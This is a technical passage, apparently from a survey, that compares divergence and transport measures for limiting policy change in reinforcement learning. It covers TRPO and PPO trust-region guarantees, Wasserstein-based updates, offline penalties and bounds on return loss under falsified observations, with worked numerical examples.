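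But the same invariance makes it impossible to tell policy A from policy B. Let $\sigma$ be the relabelling that swaps "1 km/h" and "10 km/h". The reference gives these two actions equal probability, so $\sigma$ leaves $\pi_0$ unchanged, and it turns A into B. For any measure $D$ that ignores relabelling,

$$D(A,\pi_0)=D(\sigma A,\sigma\pi_0)=D(B,\pi_0).$$

The argument does not depend on the formula for $D$, so it applies to every f-divergence, to the largest ratio, to any function of them, and to measures not yet proposed. A measure that distinguishes a barely noticeable change of speed from a jolt cannot be invariant to relabelling.

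A measure that changes when actions are relabelled cannot satisfy the data-processing inequality in full generality. Under that inequality, processing never increases the measure. Relabelling is a form of processing that can be undone, so neither the relabelling nor its reversal could increase the measure, and its value would have to stay the same.

The transport cost has a weaker form of the invariance. It stays the same if the analyst relabels the ground cost along with the actions, so that each pair of actions keeps its ground cost under the new names.

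The same conflict arises when outcomes are rescaled. Bellemare and colleagues call a measure *scale sensitive* if multiplying every outcome by a factor $c$ multiplies the measure by at most some fixed positive power of $c$. If two controllers both reduce all their changes of speed to a tenth, the $W_1$ distance between them also falls to a tenth. KL is not scale sensitive, because rescaling only relabels the outcomes and leaves KL unchanged.

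### Agreement with the ground cost

If one policy always takes action $a$ and another always takes $a'$, the natural distance between them is $c(a,a')$, the cost of replacing $a$ with $a'$. An engineer can use such pairs to test a measure, because the right answer is known. $W_1$ and $W_2$ pass this test when the ground cost is a distance. For any two different actions, total variation is 1 and KL is infinite, regardless of $c(a,a')$.

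Together with convexity, this requirement comes close to singling out transport. Take any coupling $\Gamma$ of $\pi_0$ and $\pi$. It expresses the two policies as mixtures of pairs of deterministic policies, with weight $\Gamma(a,a')$ on the pair $(a,a')$. If $D$ is convex in both policies jointly and agrees with the ground cost on each pair, then

$$D(\pi_0,\pi)\le\sum_{a,a'}\Gamma(a,a')\,c(a,a').$$

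This holds for every coupling, including the optimal one, so the optimal-transport cost is the largest of the several measures with both properties.

### Gradients from samples

The *Cramér distance* is one of these lower measures. For actions on a line, it integrates the squared difference between the two policies' cumulative probabilities, whereas $W_1$ integrates the absolute difference. The Cramér distance is 0.16 for policy A and 1.6 for policy B, while $W_1$ is 0.40 and 4.0. Bellemare and colleagues recommend the Cramér distance because it is easier to minimise from samples.

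In deep learning, the target distribution is often known only through samples, and each training step uses a small batch. A measure has *unbiased sample gradients* if the gradient computed from a batch is correct on average. The random errors in individual training steps then cancel out over time.

$W_1$ lacks this property, as a choice between two actions one unit apart shows. Let the reference take the second action with probability 0.3, and let the learner take it with probability $\theta$. The true distance is $\lvert\theta-0.3\rvert$, which is smallest at 0.3. But a learner that sees one action at a time compares itself with a reference that appears deterministic. When it sees the second action the distance is $1-\theta$, and otherwise it is $\theta$. The average is

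$$0.3(1-\theta)+0.7\,\theta=0.3+0.4\,\theta,$$

which is smallest at $\theta=0$. The learner stops taking the second action altogether. Under the Cramér distance the two terms are $(1-\theta)^2$ and $\theta^2$, and their weighted average is smallest at exactly 0.3.

Larger batches help, but rare actions remain a problem. If the reference jolts in 5 per cent of decisions, a batch of ten contains no jolts about 60 per cent of the time, and the learner still does best on average by never jolting. Bellemare and colleagues prove that for every batch size there are two-outcome distributions for which the average gradient is wrong by at least $2e^{-2}$, or about 0.27. For comparison, the true gradient for $W_1$ in the example above has size 1.

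Their experiments confirm that the bias matters. In one, the target distribution covered the outcomes 0, 1 and 10, and the model had to give 1 and 10 equal probability. Training on the Wasserstein distance with one sample per step put most of the probability on 0. Even by the true Wasserstein distance, this result was worse than minimising KL. In another, a neural network predicted the release year of songs from 90 audio features. Training on the sampled Wasserstein loss gave significantly worse predictions, while training on the Cramér distance gave the lowest error and even the lowest Wasserstein loss.

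The bias affects learners that know the reference only from samples. If the learner has both policies as lists of probabilities or as Gaussians, it can compute the transport cost and its gradient directly. KL has unbiased gradients when the sampled reference comes first, as in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$. In the opposite order, KL is infinite for any policy that takes an action missing from the batch.

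The Cramér distance is scale sensitive and has unbiased gradients, but it is a poor measure of switching cost. Moving twice as much probability quadruples the distance, so splitting a change into stages again lowers the total. Any measure with unbiased gradients has this problem, because unbiased gradients rule out the triangle inequality.

To see why, let $D(p,q)$ be the departure of a new probability $q$ from a reference probability $p$ in a choice between two actions. If gradients from single samples are unbiased, the effect of moving from $q$ to $r$ must be an average of the effects for the two possible samples, with weights $p$ and $1-p$. The difference $D(p,r)-D(p,q)$ is therefore a straight-line function of $p$. At $p=r$ it equals $-D(r,q)$, which is negative, and at $p=q$ it equals $D(q,r)$, which is positive. Now suppose that $q$ lies between $r$ and $p$. The line keeps rising from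 $q$ to $p$, so

$$D(p,r)-D(p,q)>D(q,r).$$

With $p=0.5$, $q=0.25$ and $r=0.1$, the direct change has a KL divergence of 0.511, which is greater than the two stages' combined total of $0.144+0.092=0.236$.

### The measures compared

All the measures in the table are zero for an unchanged policy and positive for any other. The entries assume a finite list of actions on a line, where the cost of replacing one action with another depends on the pair. Convexity means convexity in the new policy, and the last column refers to samples from the reference policy.

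| Measure | Symmetric | Triangle inequality | Always finite | Convex | No increase on merging | Ignores relabelling | Matches ground cost | Unbiased gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Squared Hellinger, $H^2$ | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
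| Hellinger, $H$ | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Log of largest ratio, $\ln k$ | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| $W_1$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | depends on new cost | no | yes | no |
| $W_2$ | yes | yes | yes | no | depends on new cost | no | yes | no |
| Cramér | yes | no | yes | yes | depends on new cost | no | yes | yes |

### Averages over states

A metric in each state does not guarantee a metric on whole policies. The result depends on how the analyst weights the states.

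| How the values for single states are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximum over all states | metric |
| Fixed weights, positive in every state | metric |
| Fixed weights, zero in some states | pseudometric |
| States that one of the two policies visits | neither |

A pseudometric obeys all the rules for a metric except that different policies may be at distance zero. Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026), in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that $W_2$ averaged over a fixed distribution of observations is a pseudometric. It becomes a metric if every two different policies differ somewhere on the observations that this distribution covers. A distance between occupancy measures is also a pseudometric on policies, because it ignores behaviour in states that neither policy visits.

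The measure in the last row of the table is the most common choice in practice, but Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018) point out in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* that it is not symmetric and does not have to satisfy the triangle inequality. The delivery van example shows both failures. The van's new policy never enters the depot yard but would reverse if it were there. The average total variation was 0.020 over the states the reference policy visits and 0.010 over the states the new policy visits.

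The triangle inequality fails if we add an intermediate policy that never turns in but would, like the reference, drive forwards in the yard. Averaged over the states that the starting policy visits, the departure from the reference to the intermediate policy is 0.010. The departure from the intermediate policy to the new one is zero, because they differ only in the yard, which the intermediate policy never reaches. The total is half the departure measured directly from the reference to the new policy.

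A second stage with zero distance is less of a concern than it sounds if only the return matters, because Metelli and colleagues prove that two policies at distance zero under this average have equal returns in the same environment. But the zero distance is a concern for an operator who worries about road closures that divert the van into the yard.

Fixed weights also work for an infinite list of states. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) measures the distance between two deterministic policies by adding $r^i$ for every state $i$ in which the policies choose different actions, with $r$ below one half. This is a metric because every state has a positive weight. With $r=0.1$, two policies are less than 0.001 apart only if they agree in states 0 to 3. Xia and colleagues use the metric to prove that certain queueing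 problems have an optimal policy.

One of their examples also shows that a small distance under a metric does not by itself guarantee similar returns. In state $i$ an agent can stay and earn $1-1/i$ at every step, or move to state $i+1$ and earn nothing. Starting from state 1, a policy that always moves on earns nothing, while a policy that differs only by staying in state 100 earns 0.99 per step in the long run. Yet the distance between the two policies is $10^{-100}$. Small distances imply similar returns only if the return changes continuously with the policy under that metric, which has to be proved separately for each kind of task.

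### What the uniqueness theorems establish

Some theorems show that only one measure, or one family of measures, has every property on a short list. These theorems are useful to an engineer only if the listed properties suit the task.

The best known is due to Nikolai Chentsov and concerns very small changes. If the probability of each action $a$ changes by a small amount $u_a$, the *Fisher metric* gives the change the squared length

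$$\sum_a\frac{u_a^2}{\pi(a)}.$$

Suppose an analyst now sorts the jolts into two classes by tossing a coin. The finer record contains no new information about the policy, so the length of the change should stay the same, as it does under the Fisher metric. Raising a probability of 0.05 by 0.01 contributes $0.0001/0.05=0.002$ to the squared length. After the split, two probabilities of 0.025 each rise by 0.005 and contribute 0.001 each. Chentsov proved that the Fisher metric is the only smooth way of measuring small changes with this invariance, up to a constant factor, as Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014) recount in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*. *Extending the Fisher metric to density matrices* gives the same result in terms of data processing, where the Fisher metric is the only such metric that never increases when merging or noise blurs the actions.

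This explains why the choice between KL, chi-squared, squared Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon matters so little for small updates, because all of them are then roughly proportional to the squared Fisher length. The theorem also suggests that it is better to record drift by summing $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over small steps than by summing KL, since KL is half the squared length of a small step. Along the path from 0.5 to 0.1, the sum of the lengths tends to 0.927 as the steps shrink, while the sum of the KL values tends to zero.

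Chentsov's theorem covers a single distribution, but a policy has one for each state. Montúfar and colleagues extended the theorem in three ways. Each gave a weighted sum of Fisher metrics over the states, but the weights differed, so the mathematics alone does not determine which to use. One extension gave every state a weight of 1, another divided that weight by the number of states, and the third weighted the states by a given probability distribution. In a small test problem, the third version converged fastest in the long run, provided its weights were the best possible.

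Some measures add up a separate term for each action. Earlier work had claimed that the f-divergences are the only such measures that satisfy the data-processing inequality. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) showed in *Information Measures* that this claim is false when there are only two actions.

Jiao and colleagues also proved that KL is the only f-divergence that is a Bregman divergence. Bregman divergences measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and include the squared Euclidean distance. A smooth measure with unbiased sample gradients has to be a Bregman divergence, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\Vert\pi)$ and its multiples are the only smooth f-divergences with such gradients. This helps to explain why KL is so widely used.

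None of these theorems supports using KL or the Fisher metric to penalize jolts, because they all assume that only the probabilities matter. That assumption doesn't hold for an operator whose passengers feel the difference between 1 and 10 km/h.

### Which properties each use needs

A measure of the cost of switching policies should be finite, equal zero when the policy doesn't change, and satisfy the triangle inequality, so that switching in stages never costs less than switching directly. It should also match the known cost of replacing one action with another. $W_1$ meets these conditions if the operator can justify the ground cost, which may be higher in one direction than in the other. Convexity is useful if the operator wants to run small trials.

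For a training penalty measured from one frozen reference, convexity and easily estimated gradients matter more than the triangle inequality. If the reference includes only actions that appear in the available data, an infinite penalty for all other actions is an advantage.

Any smooth f-divergence works for limiting a single update, because these divergences are nearly equivalent for small changes. An engineer who also wants to control the total drift needs to add either a comparison with a fixed reference or a running total of a metric.

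A safeguard against unspecified harms needs to react to actions that the trusted policy avoids, however rare they are. Symmetry would be a drawback here, and so would a low ground cost between a dangerous action and a safe one. The largest probability ratio fits this use best.

To compare the members of a team, an analyst needs a measure that is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality and uses the same set of observations for every pair. If the set changes from pair to pair, the distances can violate the triangle inequality, even if the measure at each observation is a metric.

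## Performance guarantees and trust regions

None of the formal properties compared so far connects departure to return. The *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, makes that connection. It uses the *advantage* of an action, $A^{\pi_0}(s,a)=Q^{\pi_0}(s,a)-V^{\pi_0}(s)$, which is how much better the action is than the reference policy's average behaviour in that state. Write $d_\pi(s)$ for the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Then

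$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_0}(s,a)\big].$$

The proof follows the new policy through a run. The advantage at each step is, on average, the reward plus $\gamma$ times the reference policy's value of the next state, minus the reference policy's value of the current state. In the discounted sum, these values cancel between successive steps. This leaves the new policy's return minus the reference policy's value of the starting state, which is $J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)$ on average.

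In a single state, the new policy's average advantage equals the gap between the two policies' averages of $Q^{\pi_0}$. Total variation limits that gap if the Q-values have a limited range, and by Lipschitz duality $W_1$ limits it if they change gradually with the action. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the Q-values of two actions in the same state, and $L$ the largest change in Q-value per unit of distance between actions. Then

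$$\lvert J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)\rvert\le\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big],\qquad \lvert J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)\rvert\le\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[W_1\big].$$

The average is over the states that the new policy visits, while the Q-values are those of the reference. Swapping the policies' roles gives a second pair of bounds, which use the reference's states and the new policy's Q-values. An operator who has run only the reference therefore lacks the states needed for the first pair and the Q-values needed for the second.

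### When the bounds are informative

Suppose the speed controller's probabilities are the same in every state, $\gamma=0.99$, and the Q-values of different actions differ by at most 0.5 points. The table gives the largest possible change in return for two cases. In the first, the Q-value falls steadily by 0.05 points per km/h. In the second, it falls by all 0.5 points between "no change" and 1 km/h, so $L$ is 0.5.

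| Policy | TV bound | $W_1$ bound, steady fall | $W_1$ bound, sudden fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 200 |

Transport distance gives the better bound when actions change slightly and their consequences change gradually, while total variation gives the better bound when the consequences change abruptly but are limited in size.

If the operator knows only that every reward lies between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, and the Q-values in a single state may span that whole range. The TV bound for policy A is then $0.40\times100/0.01=4{,}000$, although no two returns can differ by more than 100. The bound is informative only if the average TV is below $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 here. No better bound is possible from that information alone, as the earlier example of two controllers that differ only at the first junction shows. Their average TV was 0.01, and if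 one road gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, their returns differ by the full 100 points.

The constant $L$ is also hard to know, because an action affects the return through everything that follows it. Dus describes conditions under which small differences fade. Moving the state by one unit moves the distribution of next states by at most $L_S$, moving the action by one unit moves it by at most $L_A$, and the policy's action distribution moves by at most $K$ per unit of state. Dus uses $\kappa=L_S+L_AK<1$ to prove that a policy settles into a unique long-run distribution of states. The same constants bound the slope of Q. If the reward changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of state or action, then

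$$L\le\ell+\frac{\gamma L_A\,\ell\,(1+K)}{1-\gamma\kappa}\qquad\text{when }\gamma\kappa<1.$$

With $\ell=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and the other three constants at 0.5, $L$ is at most about 0.039. Raising $L_S$ to 0.9 makes $\gamma\kappa$ larger than 1, so the formula gives no bound. Tasks where small errors grow, such as balancing, tend to have $\gamma\kappa>1$.

### TRPO's lower bound

A learner that wants to improve its policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ cannot use the lemma directly, because it has no data on the states a new policy would visit. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, replaced those states with the old policy's, which gives the *surrogate* objective

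$$\hat J(\pi)=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}},\;a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\big].$$

They proved that the true return cannot be much lower than this estimate if the policies are close in every state:

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)-C\max_s\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\Vert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma\max_{s,a}\lvert A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

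One of their proofs couples the two policies so that their actions match with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step, where $\alpha$ is the largest TV in any state. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement in a run, so its error comes only from runs with two or more disagreements. The error is therefore at most proportional to $\alpha^2$, which is no larger than the largest KL in any state.

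The right-hand side equals the old return when the policy does not change, so a learner that knows the advantages exactly and maximises this bound at every update never lowers its return. But the penalty allows only tiny steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and advantages of at most 1 point, $C$ is 39,600, so keeping the penalty below one point requires a KL of less than 0.000025 nats in every state.

Language models are usually trained without discounting, which makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ infinite, so they need a different bound. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou et al., 2026) derives two for responses of at most $T$ tokens (words or word fragments). If no reward exceeds $\xi$ in size, the error of the paper's surrogate is at most $2\xi T(T-1)$ times the square of the largest TV in any state, and also at most $4\xi$ times the expected sum of TV over the response. For 1,000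 tokens, $\xi=1$ and a TV of 0.001 at every token, these bounds are about 2 and 4. Two expected rewards cannot differ by more than 2 anyway, so neither bound is useful even for this small change.

### Why the average loses the guarantee

TRPO replaces the theorem's KL penalty with a fixed limit on the KL, which allows larger steps. It applies this limit to the average KL over the states that the old policy visited, whereas the theorem uses the maximum over all states.

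A variation on the delivery van example shows what can go wrong. Under the old policy, the van turns into the depot yard once in a thousand decisions, and in the yard it reverses 5 per cent of the time. A single network controls both decisions, and an update changes them together. The van now turns in once in a hundred decisions and reverses in the yard 95 per cent of the time. Suppose that, by the old policy's Q-values, the new behaviour gains 0.01 points per decision on the main road and loses 5 points per decision in the yard.

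| | Old policy's states | New policy's states |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in the yard | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average advantage per decision | +0.005 | −0.040 |
| Change in return at $\gamma=0.99$ | +0.5 (predicted) | −4.0 (actual) |

The KL is about 0.0067 nats on the main road and 2.65 in the yard. Its average over the states the old policy visits is 0.0094, within the limit of 0.01 that Schulman and colleagues used in their robot experiments. A limit of 0.01 on the maximum KL would have ruled out the update.

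A weaker guarantee survives. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that if the average KL is at most $\delta$, an update that solves the constrained problem exactly can lower the return by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \epsilon=\max_s\big\lvert\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)]\big\rvert.$$

A bound of the same form limits how far an update can exceed a safety limit, such as a cap on expected damage. Because $\epsilon$ is again a maximum over states, a rare state with disastrous behaviour still counts. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, the possible loss is 1,400 points, which is 14 times the largest possible return if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

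The case for the average is therefore mainly experimental. Schulman and colleagues compared it with the maximum on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart with a six-parameter policy, because the maximum was too hard to compute on the others. Constraining the maximum led to somewhat slower learning and a similar final result. On harder tasks, simulated robots learned to hop and walk with TRPO, while the natural gradient method, which uses a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit, did not produce gaits that moved forward. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still makes the same substitution, starting from the guarantee with the maximum and then constraining the average over a batch.

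### What PPO's clipping limits

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from 2017, is simpler to compute than TRPO and has become the standard method for language models. For each sampled action, let $r=\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end. Once a good action has become more than 1.2 times as likely, or a bad one less than 0.8 times, that sample stops pushing the policy further.

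Clipping removes the incentive to push the probability ratio outside the clipping range, but it does not stop the ratio from moving further. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), Wang, He and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all their benchmark tasks. Because all samples share one network, the gradient from other samples can push a clipped ratio further out. The condition for this held for 25 to 45 per cent of samples, depending on the task.

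Keeping the sampled ratio within range would not bound KL either. Suppose the speed controller samples "no change", whose probability stays at 0.90, while the update moves all the probability of 10 km/h to 1 km/h. The sampled ratio is exactly 1, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\Vert\pi)$ is infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever there are at least three actions, and that KL is also unbounded for bell-curve policies. PPO checks the ratio only for the actions it sampled. If the ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 for every action in every state, TV could not exceed 0.1, because TV is half the old policy's average of $\lvert r-1\rvert$. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that bounded ratios would limit the maximum TV, which TRPO's guarantee depends on.

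Qi and colleagues describe the clipping test as a single-sample estimate of TV and show that it can be badly misleading when there are many possible actions. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, but moves only about 0.01 of the probability. Lowering a dominant token from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19, but the ratio of 0.81 is within the range. Their replacement estimates the divergence directly. In training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, it was more stable and learned faster than GRPO with ratio clipping. *TROLL* (2025) instead projects each new token distribution back inside an exact KL limit, and *BandPO* (2026) widens or narrows the clipping range according to the token's probability.

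PPO's updates may stay small for reasons other than clipping. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed clipping and tuned the other settings, including a small learning rate. The mean KL between successive policies still stayed within a trust region on all eight simulated robot tasks. None of these per-update limits bounds the drift over many updates, for the reason given earlier.

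### Transport trust regions for discrete actions

Replacing KL with a transport cost makes the trust region a budget for moving probability. Song, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods*, maximise the average advantage subject to a limit $\delta$ on the average transport cost. The solution has a simple form. All the probability at action $a$ moves to the action $a'$ with the highest value of

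$$A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a')-\beta\,c(a,a'),$$

where $\beta\ge0$ acts as a price per unit of distance, set so that the total cost meets the budget.

Suppose that in the speed controller's state, changing the speed by 1 km/h is worth 0.2 points more than "no change", and changing it by 10 km/h is worth 1 point more. At $\beta=0.15$, the net gain from moving probability from "no change" to 1 km/h is $0.2-0.15=0.05$, and the net gain from moving it to 10 km/h is $1-1.5=-0.5$. All 0.90 of the probability at "no change" therefore moves to 1 km/h. At $\beta=0.05$, it all moves to 10 km/h instead. With a limit of 0.45 km/h, the right $\beta$ is 0.2, where staying and moving to 1 km/h are equally good, and half of the 0.90 moves. This limit favours the change with the largest gain per km/h. A KL limit would favour the 10 km/h change, because both changes are equally rare under the old policy and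 the larger one has the higher advantage.

Song and colleagues prove that, with exact advantages, the update never lowers the return, whatever $\beta$ is. The update moves probability only to an action whose advantage is higher by at least $\beta c(a,a')$. The new policy's average advantage over the old one is therefore non-negative in every state, so by the performance difference lemma its return is at least as high. This guarantee does not depend on staying close to the old policy, since it holds even at $\beta=0$, when the learner switches to the action with the highest advantage however far away it is.

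Distance matters once the advantage estimates contain errors. If each estimate is wrong by up to $e$, Song and colleagues' bound subtracts $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 for $e=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. They note that the known bound for KL-based updates has the same error term. But the update makes a move only if its estimated gain exceeds the penalty $\beta c(a,a')$, so the true gain is at least $\beta c(a,a')-2e$. If the penalty for even the shortest move exceeds $2e$, every move has a positive true gain and the update is still safe. However, a high penalty also blocks small real improvements, and Song and colleagues' proof of convergence to the best policy requires $\beta$ to fall to zero.

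### Continuous actions

Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies*, extend the approach to continuous states and actions. To avoid solving a transport problem in every state, they prove that the whole problem has the same optimal value as a minimisation over one number:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\delta+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}},\;a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\max_{a'}\big(A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a')-\lambda\,c(a,a')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

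The problem is convex in $\lambda$, and its solution also specifies where each action's probability should go, so the learner never has to compute a transport cost. The proof assumes bounded sets of states and actions, and advantages and costs that vary continuously. When several destinations are equally good, Terpin and colleagues mix the nearest and the furthest so that the update uses exactly the budget, while Song and colleagues resolve the tie with a linear program.

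The two kinds of trust region limit a Gaussian policy differently. Suppose the advantage increases linearly with the action and the ground cost is squared distance. Under a transport budget of $\delta$, the best update shifts every action by $\sqrt\delta$, or 0.1 km/h for a budget of 0.01, however wide the policy is. Under a KL limit of 0.01 nats with fixed width $\sigma$, the mean can shift by $0.14\sigma$, which is 1.4 km/h at $\sigma=10$ and 0.014 km/h at $\sigma=0.1$. The KL limit therefore allows smaller shifts as the policy narrows, while the transport limit allows the same shift at any width.

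*Wasserstein Policy Optimization*, by Pfau, Davies and colleagues (2025), shares its name with Song and colleagues' method but has no transport limit. It uses $W_2$ to define the direction of steepest improvement, so each sampled action moves in the direction that increases its Q-value. For a Gaussian policy, the mean moves by the average slope of Q over the sampled actions. This update equals the ordinary policy gradient in expectation but can be much less noisy. For example, if Q is linear in the action, every sample gives the same update to the mean.

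The implementation limits departure with a KL penalty against a past version of the policy. Without it, the policy collapsed early onto a single action and failed to learn, especially on a fusion-control task. The part of the penalty that restrained the policy's spread improved stability, while the part that restrained its mean mostly slowed learning. Pfau and colleagues say a Wasserstein penalty would be more consistent mathematically, but they leave it to future work. Their results therefore support the transport-based update direction but are not evidence for transport as a measure of departure.

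### Benchmark results

Song and colleagues averaged rewards over the last 10 per cent of training episodes, with five runs per discrete task and ten per continuous one. The table shows means and standard deviations for some of the tasks.

| Task | Actions | Transport update | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | discrete | −45 ± 27 | −202 ± 3 | −381 ± 34 |
| Chain | discrete | 3,549 ± 197 | 3,522 ± 258 | 3,506 ± 237 |
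| CartPole | discrete | 388 ± 54 | 297 ± 65 | 193 ± 45 |
| Acrobot | discrete | −162 ± 8 | −248 ± 33 | −103 ± 5 |
| HalfCheetah | continuous | 2,050 ± 108 | 1,158 ± 35 | 1,628 ± 136 |
| Hopper | continuous | 3,208 ± 259 | 2,035 ± 248 | 2,321 ± 233 |
| Ant | continuous | 1,863 ± 271 | 21 ± 10 | 1,487 ± 206 |

The transport update did best on every task shown except Acrobot, though on Chain the differences were well within the noise. Similarity between actions cannot explain the results on Chain, CartPole and Acrobot, because the ground cost there was 1 for replacing any action with another. With that cost, the transport distance equals total variation, so the trust region was a limit on total variation. Song and colleagues mention a more informative cost for discrete actions only in Taxi, where setting the cost of swaps between driving moves and passenger actions to 4 instead of 1 improved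 performance. For continuous actions they used real distances, but they also used a flexible network that can represent a distribution of any shape, whereas TRPO and PPO normally use Gaussian distributions, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

A more controlled test changed only the constraint. On Chain, the KL constraint did slightly better when the learner estimated advantages from 1,000 samples, and the transport constraint did better with 100 or 250. Song and colleagues attribute this to the filter described above, because the KL update responds to any difference in estimated advantage and the transport update responds only to large ones. Since the ground cost was again 0 or 1, the result is evidence for using a threshold on noisy estimates rather than a geometry of actions.

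Terpin and colleagues also report advantages over existing methods in some control tasks. Pfau and colleagues compared their method with three others on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. It came close to the best performer on nearly all the tasks, though it was often slower on those with a four-legged "dog". They also had one agent control several humanoids at once. The method began to learn earlier than the others with one humanoid, and its lead was larger with five, which have 105 action dimensions, although all the methods then reached similar final rewards. On the fusion task, it scored slightly higher than the method that had first solved such problems.

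Zhu and colleagues chose not to rank methods by performance in their survey, because results depend heavily on the environment and experimental settings. The benchmarks support transport as a workable alternative to KL, but there is little evidence that action geometry itself improves training.

### Learning from fixed data

An offline learner cannot safely rely on these bounds, because its Q-values for actions missing from its dataset are unreliable. Instead, it usually subtracts a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) tested four such penalties in one algorithm: KL with an estimated behaviour policy, KL estimated by a trained critic, a Wasserstein distance also estimated by a trained critic, and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples through a similarity function. On simulated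 robots, with data from partly trained policies, no penalty was consistently better or worse than the others.

That result concerns average scores on a few tasks and does not make the measures interchangeable. For instance, the earlier result of Zhao, Ji and colleagues shows that the order of the policies in KL determines whether the penalty keeps a learner away from actions missing from the data.

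Recent offline methods have made transport penalties easier to compute. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (Omura et al., 2025) learns the transport map directly, without an adversarial critic, and reports results comparable to or better than those of widely used methods on a standard benchmark. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) first trains a network that turns random noise into actions like those in the data, over many small steps. It then trains a one-step policy to choose high-value actions while staying close to the first network's output for the same noise. Sharing the noise couples their actions, so the average squared gap between those actions is an upper bound on $W_2^2$. The method performed strongly across 73 tasks. Both papers changed the policy network or the training procedure along with the penalty, so neither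 overturns the 2019 finding about the divergence alone.

### Falsified observations

The return bound also applies when an attacker tampers with an agent's inputs. If the true state is $s$ and the agent sees $\hat s$, it draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$. If the attacker falsifies observations in a fixed way, the agent in effect follows a different policy, and the loss in return depends on how far that policy is from the intended one.

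Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved that the loss of value from any starting state is at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max\lvert R\rvert\;\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big),$$

where $B(s)$ is the set of observations that the attacker can substitute for $s$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front of the TV is 19,802, while no two returns differ by more than 200. The bound is informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by no more than about 0.01. Its main use has been in training, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues penalise the difference between the actions chosen on true and on falsified inputs.

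For a deterministic controller, any change in action gives a TV of 1, but the $W_1$ bound can still help. Suppose a 20-centimetre error in the measured gap to the car ahead changes the chosen speed by at most 0.1 km/h, and the Q-value changes by at most 0.05 points per km/h. At $\gamma=0.99$, an attack that causes such errors lowers the return by at most $0.05\times0.1/0.01=0.5$ points.

Later methods certify the return of a whole run without going through the largest TV. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation. If the return then exceeds some threshold with probability $p$, and the attacker's changes over the whole run have total Euclidean length at most $B$, the probability under attack is at least

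$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

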